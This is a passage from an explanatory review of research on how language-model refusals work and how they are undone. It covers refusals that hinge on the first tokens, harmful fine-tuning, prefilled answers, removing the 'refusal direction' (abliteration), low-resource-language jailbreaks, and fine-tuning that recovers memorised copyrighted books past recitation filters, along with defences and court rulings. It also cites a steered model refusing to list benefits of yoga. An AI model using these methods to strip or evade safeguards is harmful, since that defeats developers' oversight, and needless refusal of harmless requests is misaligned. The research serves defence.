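The first factor is the probability of the answer's first token, and the second is the probability of everything after it. If training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.0001, the whole answer becomes 5,000 times less likely, even if the second factor doesn't change. The developer's tests would then find hardly any harmful answers. But if that first token appears anyway, the model is as likely to complete the answer as it was before training.

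Nothing in the usual training data discourages this shortcut. People don't write example answers that start explaining how to break into a house and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could lose it reward. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the argument mathematically for both imitation and DPO. A base model tends to continue a text the way it began. Under this assumption, the first training step barely changes the predictions late in an answer, and the same then holds for each later step.

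The shortcut also helps explain why further training removes refusals so quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples. The loss was highest at the first few tokens, so training changed the model's predictions for those tokens most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four weight updates and to 87.9% after six.

### Making refusals reach further

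Qi and colleagues' main remedy was to train on examples that the usual data lack, in which the answer starts with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switches to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on 256 such examples, together with ordinary instructions to keep it useful. When answers were made to start with five harmful tokens, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With forty tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model also resisted other attacks better. On one test set, an automated search for a string of characters that makes the model comply succeeded in 19.0% of cases, down from 65.6%. The retrained model was almost as useful as before. In a comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred its answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the refusals.

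Their other remedy protects the first tokens during later fine-tuning. It multiplies the push that each training token exerts on the weights by

$$
w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)
$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the model before fine-tuning, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO. At the start the two models are identical and $w_t$ is 1. Suppose a token has since become ten times more likely. With $\beta_t = 2$, which the team used for the second to fifth tokens, $w_t$ is now about 0.02, so this token hardly affects the weights any more. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, which they used after the fifth token, $w_t$ is still 0.89.

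After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers in 4.6% of cases with this protection and 88.9% without it. After harmless training in summarising conversations, it gave harmful answers in 3.2% of cases with the protection and 23.4% without, and the summaries were nearly as good. On school mathematics, the protection lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4% but did not lower Gemma's. Since the constraint applies mainly to five tokens, these results are good causal evidence that those tokens matter. The protection is useful to a company that fine-tunes models on its own servers for customers, but it doesn't restrain people who have the weights, because they can train with a loss that leaves it out.

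Later work has tried to make safety training affect the whole answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained a model in stages and measured how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer became. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, log-probability fell by an average of 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with staged training. If these are natural logarithms, a typical token became about 27 times less likely with ordinary training and 8,100 times less likely with staged training. So although ordinary safety training is described as "shallow", it still has some effect deep in an answer.

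*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains the model to assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies. The trained and untrained versions then differ mostly in the assessment, and most sharply near the decision. Overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, so safety still depends heavily on an early point in the output. But training also made the reply after that point harder to redirect.

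Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested whether models would refuse to continue a harmful answer when a few dozen to 2,500 tokens of it were already in place. With 500 tokens, an ordinary Gemma-2-9B almost never refused. A version trained with Qi and colleagues' recovery examples refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. Training on recovery examples thus seems to move the weak point further into the answer without removing it.

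Zhang and colleagues' alternative does not change the weights. Chat models receive conversations with hidden markers showing whose turn it is, and safety training teaches them to refuse right after the marker that opens the model's turn. Inserting this marker again in the middle of an answer often makes the model refuse there too. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. Another version uses a linear readout of the activations at the inserted marker to determine whether to stop the answer. It blocked nearly all harmful continuations at every depth tested, including in a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when the marker was inserted. That model's activations contained the information that the answer was harmful even when the model did not refuse.

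### The refusal direction

The other place to look is the model's activations just before it starts to answer. A layer's $d$ activations for a request can be treated as a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. In the Qwen2.5 family, $d$ is 1,536 for the model with 1.5 billion weights and 5,120 for the one with 14 billion. If refused requests tend to lie in one region and answered requests in another, the line from the centre of one group to the centre of the other gives a direction. In the notation of Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, a study of refusals in 18 languages, it is

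$$
\hat r = \frac{\bar h_R - \bar h_C}{\lVert \bar h_R - \bar h_C \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = \hat r \cdot h(x)
$$

Here $\bar h_R$ is the average activation on requests that the model refused, $\bar h_C$ is the average on those it complied with, and dividing by the length of their difference gives $\hat r$ a length of one. The score $s(x)$ measures how far a new request's activations $h(x)$ lie along $\hat r$. Ifebi and colleagues model refusal as occurring when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold.

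Suppose a model's activations had only two dimensions, and that refused requests averaged $(6, 5)$ and answered requests averaged $(2, 2)$. The difference is $(4, 3)$, which has length 5, so the refusal direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$. The refused average scores $0.8 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 5 = 7.8$ and the answered average scores 2.8, so a simple threshold would be halfway between them, at 5.3. A new request at $(5, 3)$ scores 5.8, so we would expect the model to refuse it. A request at $(3, 4)$ scores 4.8, so we would expect an answer. A request at $(2, 7)$ also scores 5.8, although its activations are far from $(5, 3)$, because the score ignores differences at right angles to the refusal direction. If a single direction fully explained refusal, most differences in topic or language would be of this kind.

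Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, assuming that a chat model mostly refuses harmful instructions and answers harmless ones. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and each of several token positions, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects. Suppressing this direction largely switched off refusal in all 13 models. A model edited this way is called abliterated.

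Pushing activations along the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. One Gemma model declined to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This shows that the direction influences refusal rather than merely accompanying it. The experiment shows that one direction is enough to control refusal, but not whether other directions could do the same.

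### One direction or many

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many other directions that control refusal. Instead of taking averages, they used optimisation to search for directions that would do this and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. In every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, they found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all mixtures of a few basic directions, with no negative weights. In the two-dimensional example, if $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and every such mixture of them controlled refusal, they would form a cone, and $(0.8, 0.6)$ would be one direction inside it. Larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

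Even directions at right angles can influence each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if suppressing one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions that affect refusal passed this test, though each new one was weaker than the last. In a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, suppressing several at once had more effect than suppressing one, which suggests that they belong to partly separate mechanisms.

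However, Wollschläger and colleagues used Arditi and colleagues' direction to generate the target answers for their search. All the new directions are therefore ways of reproducing the effects of the old one. Wollschläger and colleagues note that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues largely reconcile the two results in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026). They asked how many directions it takes before adding another no longer improves control. One direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, and several different directions each worked on their own. When they told the models to refuse everything, including questions about nuclear fusion, five directions together could not reliably control the refusals. The study covers only two small models, with 3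 and 8 billion weights, and 50 test requests per condition.

A model may also refuse for different reasons, such as a dangerous request, an ability the model lacks, or a question that is missing a crucial detail. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of 53 to 66 degrees, and a few pairs were close to right angles. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

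Yet the 11 directions acted almost like a single control. Pushing along any of them made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in much the same proportion. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, from citing a policy to asking for missing details. The geometry makes this less surprising. In the example above, the refusal direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the vertical direction $(0, 1)$ have a similarity of 0.6, so a push of 10 units along the vertical raises the refusal score by 6. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions would have a similarity close to zero, so a similarity of 0.5 is high.

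Suppression had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, the models stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, beyond their abilities or based on treating the model as a person. Joad and colleagues then split the activations into many small features, of which only a few are active at a time. Some features were active in most kinds of refusal, while many less common ones were specific to particular styles. Mistaken refusals may be more complicated. According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), the activations behind refusals of harmless requests spread over more dimensions than those behind refusals of harmful ones, so a single direction captures less of them.

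Users often can't tell whether a model is unable or unwilling to answer, and the two kinds of refusal also overlap inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 213 sets of four closely matched questions: one about something the model could not know, one unsafe, and a similar version of each that the model should answer. The "don't know" and "won't say" directions had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most, and they separated in later layers. A readout fitted to unsafe questions also identified unknowable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one fitted to unknowable questions identified unsafe ones with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that a model first decides to refuse and then determines the reason. The separation in later layers could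 help an auditor tell a hidden ability from a missing one, but the study included only questions on which all six models behaved as intended, so ordinary requests may be harder to sort.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues computed their direction from harmful and harmless instructions, so it could represent either "this is harmful" or "I will refuse". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can represent the two separately. The paper examined requests that the model had handled wrongly, either answering a harmful one or refusing a harmless one. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped these requests by whether they were harmful, whatever the model did next, while activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, grouped them by whether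 the model refused.

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested the difference between harmfulness and refusal causally. They added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along a direction for harmfulness changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Under a post on the work, *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that "No" answers the question and so is not a refusal. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may mainly bring out refusal words that vary with context, and that it remains open whether models represent the idea of declining. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the refusal direction does not represent harm than of what it does represent.

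Models also seem to keep recognizing harm after fine-tuning removes their refusals. After Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the models' internal signal for harm stayed largely the same. This fits the idea that refusal is a removable layer. The signal can also be used to filter requests. In one Qwen2 model, a classifier based on it caught 75% of harmful requests phrased persuasively, while Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model, caught 17.8%.

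In some successful attacks, the model recognizes the harm too late. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tracked the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B during three kinds of attack. One kind weakened only the refusal signal, another weakened only the harm signal, and the third weakened both. In the first two kinds, both signals were strong again while the model was writing its harmful answer, but it kept writing. The researchers then trained the models so that harmful requests and harmful answers activate both signals. This reduced attack success rates by a factor of about 4.7 in both models, averaged over four kinds of attack, without increasing refusals of harmless requests. They did not test the method against people who alter the weights.

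The distinction also helps explain why refusals are weaker in some languages. When Ifebi and colleagues translated harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 8% on average in the five languages with the most training data and with over 70% in languages with little. These rates count every coherent answer that was not a refusal, including useless ones. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, a readout could still separate harmful from harmless requests well, so the model had the information, but its activations often did not reach far enough along the refusal direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, the readout did little better than chance in the late layers. More refusal training might fix the problem in the first four languages, but fixing it in Yoruba and Zulu probably requires a model that understands those languages better.

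### Putting the direction back

If fine-tuning weakens the refusal signal but leaves the rest of the mechanism in place, it should be possible to restore refusals without retraining. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues did this in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (November 2026). They took versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance, and changed the weights to strengthen the original model's refusal direction again, mainly on inputs that resemble harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates before and after the repair, in percent, and the change in refusals of 1,000 harmless instructions, in percentage points.

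| Fine-tuned model | Automated string attack, before | After | Harmful requests in the model's field, before | After | Change in harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 31 | 6 | 28.8 | 11.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-2, law | 66 | 43 | 17.0 | 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-2, finance | 62 | 47 | 8.5 | 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 36 | 0 | 20.0 | 5.4 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 66 | 1 | 71.8 | 7.0 | +1.3 |

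The repair worked very well on Gemma-2 and unevenly on Llama-2. For the Llama-2 finance model, the improvement on harmful financial requests was about two of 142 test prompts. The repair more consistently kept false refusals low, whereas a cruder method, adding the refusal direction to every activation, raised refusals of harmless instructions by 89 to 99 points.

In the medical Llama-2 model, the original model's direction worked better than a new one computed from the fine-tuned model. At the repaired layer, the signal along each direction had shrunk by about a quarter. Almost all of this loss came from earlier layers passing on a weaker signal, rather than from the repaired layer's own weights. The repair therefore compensates for the damage without reversing it, which may be why it still works when the exact site of the damage is unknown.

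Chhabra and colleagues chose the strength of the repair separately for each model, and a company applying it to a new model would have to do the same. They tested only two older, fairly small model families, and they expect that attackers who adapt to the repair could get around it. The repair also requires a version of the model that still refuses, from which to take the direction. A company whose medical or legal assistant has lost some of its refusals by accident can usually use the original model for this, but someone who removed the refusals on purpose has no reason to restore them.

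## Copyrighted books and authors' styles: what further training brings back

Copyright protects the words an author wrote, but generally not the author's style. Anyone may publish a novel about lonely men who cook spaghetti and listen to jazz, in the manner of Haruki Murakami, as long as the sentences are new. But a court can find infringement if a book closely follows another's detailed plot or distinctive character, even without repeating its wording. Copyright usually doesn't protect a phrase of only a few words by itself.

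Developers guard against models copying books and imitating authors' styles. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) lists refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and standing instructions not to imitate living artists. Those instructions usually go further than copyright law requires.

Books also make it easier to check whether training removed an ability or only hid it, because researchers can compare a model's output with the book's text.

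### Fine-tuning on plot summaries

Liu and colleagues tested 81 books by 47 contemporary authors on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The first two are hosted models that customers can fine-tune through their developers' services, and the third is open-weight. All three decline to recite long passages from copyrighted books when a user asks directly.

The team divided the books into passages of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They fine-tuned the three models to turn the summaries back into passages, which is close to what commercial writing assistants do. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books not in the fine-tuning data and collected 100 outputs per passage, about 7.3 million in all.

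For 15 of the authors, the fine-tuning data came from the same author's other books. For the remaining 32, it came only from Murakami's novels. The Murakami experiment is the better test of whether a model had already memorized a book, because training on his novels cannot teach it the text of *The Hunger Games*.

### Counting the copied words

Liu and colleagues' measure, book memorization coverage, is the share of a book's words that appear in a long enough match with at least one output:

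$$
\text{bmc@}k = \frac{1}{|B|}\,\Big|\bigcup_{i}\bigcup_{t=1}^{100} C_k(g_{i,t})\Big|
$$

Here $|B|$ is the number of words in the book, and $g_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th output for passage $i$. $C_k(g)$ is the set of word positions in the book that lie inside an exact match of at least $k$ words with the output $g$. The union $\bigcup$ counts each word position once, however often the model reproduces it. The team used $k = 5$ and compared each output with the whole book. A model can also copy phrases from the summary, so they removed from each match any longer phrases it shared with the summary, then discarded any remainder shorter than five words.

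Suppose a book consists of these 20 words: "The ferry left before dawn and nobody on the pier had thought to wave at the old man in grey." Suppose also that the summary contains the phrase "the old man in grey" and that the model produces four outputs.

| Output | Match with the book | Positions covered |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry left before dawn, but the harbour was awake. | The first five words | 1–5 |
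| She thought to wave at the old man in grey. | Nine words, but five are in the summary and the other four are too few | None |
| By then nobody on the pier had thought to wave. | Eight words | 7–14 |
| It was just before dawn and nobody on the pier spoke. | Seven words | 4–10 |

Together the outputs cover positions 1 to 14, so coverage is 14/20, or 70%. This is an unbroken run of 14 words, although no single output matches more than nine in a row. Coverage therefore measures how much of a book a model can produce over many attempts, which is more than any one user would receive. Only someone who already has the book can tell which fragments are genuine.

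### How much of a book comes back

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4%, and it never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. Average coverage across the three models was 35.2% after fine-tuning on the same author's other books and 48.5% after fine-tuning on Murakami. For a few books, coverage was around 90%, and the longest run exceeded 460 words.

The two averages come from different books, so the higher one for Murakami does not mean that training on his novels works better than training on an author's own. The Murakami tests included many bestsellers, such as *The Da Vinci Code* and *A Game of Thrones*, and popular books tended to come back more fully. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of ratings on the book-review site Goodreads was 0.70.

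Some of the coverage is due to chance, because a hundred outputs per passage contain a lot of text and common phrases are bound to turn up in it. To estimate how much, Liu and colleagues compared fine-tuned outputs for one book with an unrelated book and found average coverage of 11.1%. Comparing two published books with each other gave 0.9%. GPT-4o's 7.4% before fine-tuning is therefore no evidence of memorisation, while 35.2% is about three times the chance level. The real chance level may be somewhat higher, since an output about the same characters and events as a book probably shares more stock phrases with it than an output about something else.

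Longer matches are much harder to explain by chance. The table counts each covered word under the longest match that contains it. The last two columns multiply these shares by average coverage, so they are approximate.

| Length of match | Share of covered words, trained on Murakami | Share of covered words, trained on same author | Share of whole book, trained on Murakami | Share of whole book, trained on same author |
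|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% | 37% | 32% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.6% |

So most of the headline coverage consists of fragments of a dozen words or fewer. In a typical book, matches of at least 50 words made up less than 3% of the text. But matches that long covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* in GPT-4o, and 41.6% of *Sapiens* in Gemini. No other combination of book and model passed 40%.

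Coverage can also hide large differences between books. These results come from models fine-tuned on the same author's other books.

| Book | Model | Coverage | Longest run in one output | Separate runs of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Normal People* | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9% | 18 words | 0 |
| *Americanah* | GPT-4o | 38.5% | 212 words | 30 |
| *Conversations with Friends* | GPT-4o | 45.1% | 21 words | 1 |
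| *The Remains of the Day* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.6% | 175 words | 80 |
| *Never Let Me Go* | GPT-4o | 60.8% | 225 words | 117 |

*Normal People* and *Americanah* have nearly the same coverage, but DeepSeek never produced more than 18 consecutive words of *Normal People*, while GPT-4o wrote out most of a page of *Americanah*. A publisher who wants to know whether a model can reproduce a particular book should look first at the long runs of consecutive words.

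More detailed summaries did not bring back more text, which is evidence against the objection that the summaries gave the text away. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between summary and passage in four ways, from shared names to similarity of meaning, and all the correlations with the length of the longest match were within 0.09 of zero. But the summaries were about half as long as the passages, kept the characters' names and followed the original order of sentences, so the experiment does not show how well a one-line description would work.

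### The same books before and after instruction training

Only the developers of GPT-4o and Gemini can examine those models' base versions. Meta publishes both the base version of Llama-3.1-405B and the version it trained to follow instructions, so Liu and colleagues could test the two on the same books.

| Version of Llama-3.1-405B | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| After instruction training | 10.5% to 24.5% |
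| After further fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

The base model reproduced passages of up to 2,680 words. After instruction training, the score for the lowest-scoring book fell to about chance level, and a developer who tested only that version might have thought the text was gone. Fine-tuning on a different author's work then recovered most of it. Two French novels showed the same pattern, although all the fine-tuning data were in English.

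This is stronger evidence for the wrapper hypothesis than the return of unsafe answers after harmless fine-tuning, because a model could not produce a long exact match by guessing. But the recovery was incomplete. Instruction training may have erased part of the text, or the fine-tuning may have failed to recover part of what was still there, and the coverage figures are not enough to tell which. Meta also distributes the base version of Llama, which never had a guardrail, so someone who wants the text of a novel from Llama does not have to remove one.

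### Why one author's novels revive another's

The choice of Murakami seems not to have mattered. Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave very similar results. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels also did so when the team tested the models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories raised coverage of Atwood's book only slightly and produced almost no long matches.

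Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning text must overlap with what the model learned in its main training. Woolf's novels are all over the internet, so the models have almost certainly memorised parts of them, and practice at reproducing one memorised book may restore access to others. The results fit this explanation, but the machine-written stories used as a control came from a collection called SimpleStories, and a model that learns to write simple stories may stop writing like Atwood, regardless of what it has memorised. Fine-tuning on recent novels by human authors, published after the models' training data were collected, would separate the two explanations. The comparison between Woolf and the machine-written stories also used only one test book.

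The models often reproduced a different passage of the book from the one summarised in the request. This was true of 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's. Summaries of 23 different passages in Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* all produced the same passage. These unrequested passages were 4.4 times as likely as random ones to be among the 10% most similar to the request. The models therefore seem to retrieve text by theme as well as by plot, so someone who fine-tunes a model to write in an author's style could unknowingly publish that author's sentences.

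The three models also memorised much the same material. Coverage per book correlated at 0.90 or higher between every pair of models. The particular words overlapped nearly as much between two models as between repeated runs of the same model, which suggests that the developers used many of the same sources.

The evidence on what those sources were is weaker. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest matches from each book. Matches missing from both collections would suggest that the models learned from complete books. About 90% of the matches longer than 150 words were missing when the search required identical punctuation and capital letters, but only about 13% were missing when it ignored such differences. The team also found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or Library Genesis, two pirated collections. This shows that complete copies were available, but it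 is at best circumstantial evidence that a given developer used them.

### Recitation filters

Gemini also has a guardrail outside its weights, which fine-tuning did not remove. When an output matches a known work too closely, Google's service returns an empty answer with "recitation" as the reason. Liu and colleagues encountered this with *Twilight*, *The Kite Runner*, *Sapiens* and several other books. The filter lowered some of Gemini's scores, so they understate what the model has memorised.

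Gemini's coverage of *Sapiens* was still 85.1%, even though the book triggered the filter. Coverage is a harsh test for a filter because one success in 100 attempts is enough for a word to count. Suppose that every output for a passage contains copied text and that the filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one of 100 outputs gets through is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, even though a user who tries once would be blocked 95% of the time.

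Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books for the filter to use. The filter must compare outputs with stored data, but that data could be a table of fingerprints (short codes computed from phrases) rather than readable text. Either way, Google must have identified which works to protect, and such a filter doesn't protect books that aren't on the list.

### Imitating an author's style

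Fine-tuning can also make a model much better at imitating an author's style without copying sentences. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, 2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with writers who had trained in graduate creative-writing programmes. Both groups wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers then chose between two excerpts at a time without knowing who or what had written them. The readers included 28 people with the same graduate training as the writers and a group of college-educated general readers.

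After the models were fine-tuned on an author's books, both groups of readers preferred the models' excerpts to those of the human writers, the general readers by a wider margin. Fine-tuning also made the text harder for software to identify as machine-written. AI-text detectors flagged 97% of the excerpts from models given only instructions and examples in the prompt, and 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

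The experiment shows that fine-tuned models can imitate authors well enough to compete with skilled writers over a page or so, but it provides little evidence about whole novels. It is less clear that fine-tuning restored an existing ability. A base model trained on an author's books may already be able to write like that author, and later training may hide this ability behind the usual chatbot style. Or the models may have learned much of the skill from the new examples. Comparing a base model with its finished and fine-tuned versions, as Liu and colleagues did for memorised text, could help distinguish these possibilities.

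A guardrail against copying does not protect authors from this kind of competition, because a recitation filter checks for existing text and the imitations can be entirely original in wording. Chakrabarty argues that the imitations are still relevant in American copyright cases, where courts consider whether a use harms the market for the original.

### Guardrails in American courts

In comments to the US Copyright Office in 2023, OpenAI wrote that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google took the same position. The results of Liu and colleagues make this hard to maintain in the ordinary sense of the words. A model that can write out hundreds of words of a novel must hold them in some form, although whether that form counts as a copy is a legal question.

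In the United States, the main dispute has been about fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors, including how much the defendant copied and how the copying affects the market for the original. In 2025, federal judges in California found that training on books was fair use in two cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, about Claude, and *Kadrey v. Meta*, about Llama. Liu and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, argue that both rulings depended on a lack of evidence that the models reproduced the authors' books. If so, a guardrail that stops a model from reproducing passages can help its developer win, even if the model's weights still contain them.

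The US Copyright Office similarly concluded in its May 2025 report that the amount a developer copied for training should count less heavily against fair use when guardrails effectively prevent infringing output. It also warned that users might get far more text from works a model has memorised than from the snippets in Google Books, Google's searchable library of scanned books.

Liu and colleagues' central legal argument relies on a comparison with Google Books. Authors had objected that hackers might break into Google's library and release the scans. In 2015 an appeals court dismissed this as hypothetical because Google's security was impressive. But it accepted that badly secured copies could threaten an author's market enough to outweigh a valuable use. On this view, fine-tuning that releases memorised books is evidence of bad security. A court might also accept a guardrail one year and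 reject it the next, after someone finds a new way around it.

The team needed a detailed summary of every few hundred words, made from the book itself, and collected 100 outputs for each. For most books, this produced many short fragments. A developer could therefore argue that the experiment is an impractical way to avoid buying a book. That argument is persuasive for *Normal People* but much less so for *Coraline*, and it does not address a writing service that fine-tunes a model for ordinary reasons and then sells customers passages from someone else's novel.

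The two California cases have not settled the matter, and other courts are free to disagree with both decisions. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion over its pirated books, and *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) dates the final approval to July 2026. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the judge had found that the company stored more than 7 million such books. The settlement covered how Anthropic acquired and kept the books, so it left the ruling on training in place. In *Kadrey*, the judge ruled for Meta on the evidence those authors had presented, but wrote that such copying will often be illegal.

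In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a fair use defence from ROSS Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had used a rival's case summaries to build a legal search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expected others to test its reasoning in such cases almost at once.

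### Is the model itself a copy?

European courts have dealt more directly with what the weights contain, and have reached opposite conclusions. *Getty Images v. Stability AI* was a British case about an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about the generator's outputs after Stability added a guardrail that blocked the prompts in question, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Getty also dropped its claim about training, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. That left the argument that the model was itself an infringing copy, which Stability had brought into the country.

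In November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that training on Getty's pictures had altered the model's weights, but held that the weights do not store the pictures and are "purely the product of the patterns and features" the model has learned (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). Both sides claimed victory (Lewis Silkin, 2025). Stability said the judgment resolved the core copyright concerns. Getty pointed to a finding that Stability had infringed its trade marks and that the model's provider, not the user, was responsible.

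Liu and colleagues think the British copyright decision might have gone the other way if the evidence had shown that the weights retained copies. A developer can choose to train in a country with permissive law, but distributing a model that contains copies may infringe copyright in every country where people can obtain it.

The High Court allowed Getty to appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" could have far-reaching effects on AI models and software generally (Tobitt, 2025). The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

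A Munich court reached the opposite conclusion in the same month as the High Court. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court held that memorised lyrics are a reproduction under German law, because the model fixes them in physical form and people can make them perceptible again. Comparing the original lyrics with the model's response to a simple prompt was enough to show memorisation, without any fine-tuning.

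OpenAI had relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. The court replied that lyrics remaining in the finished model serve no further analysis, as Mondaq explains. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the model and in its outputs, and to pay compensation. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

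A filter can meet only half of such an order, because it can keep lyrics from reaching users but can't remove them from the model. The court acknowledged that removing training data from a finished model is technically difficult, and left it to the provider to prevent further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests output limits and filters, along with licences or retraining for later versions. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany, so a developer might also move the model out of the country.

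OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling, according to Briefly's *German court rules against OpenAI in music copyright case*. MME (2026) reports that the company appealed in early December 2025, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. On July 31, 2026, the lower court also ruled against Suno, an American company whose AI model generates music, in a case about six well-known songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court again treated memorisation in the model as reproduction and again refused to apply the data-mining exception.

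The Court of Justice of the European Union may eventually have to resolve the question for all member states. Its first case on generative AI concerns what Google's Gemini shows users. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026, according to McDermott (2026), in *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries*. He suggested that Google could be liable for answers that infringe copyright, though his opinion does not bind the judges. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* treats this as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles.

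## Artists' styles and characters in image generators

An image in the style of a living illustrator may not copy any existing picture, so a filter has no original to compare it with, as it would for text copied from a book. Developers therefore restrict styles mostly by restricting words, especially artists' names. Characters, which copyright can protect, are easier to define. But a model learns both styles and characters from captioned pictures, and developers restrict both with much the same tools.

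### How words reach the picture

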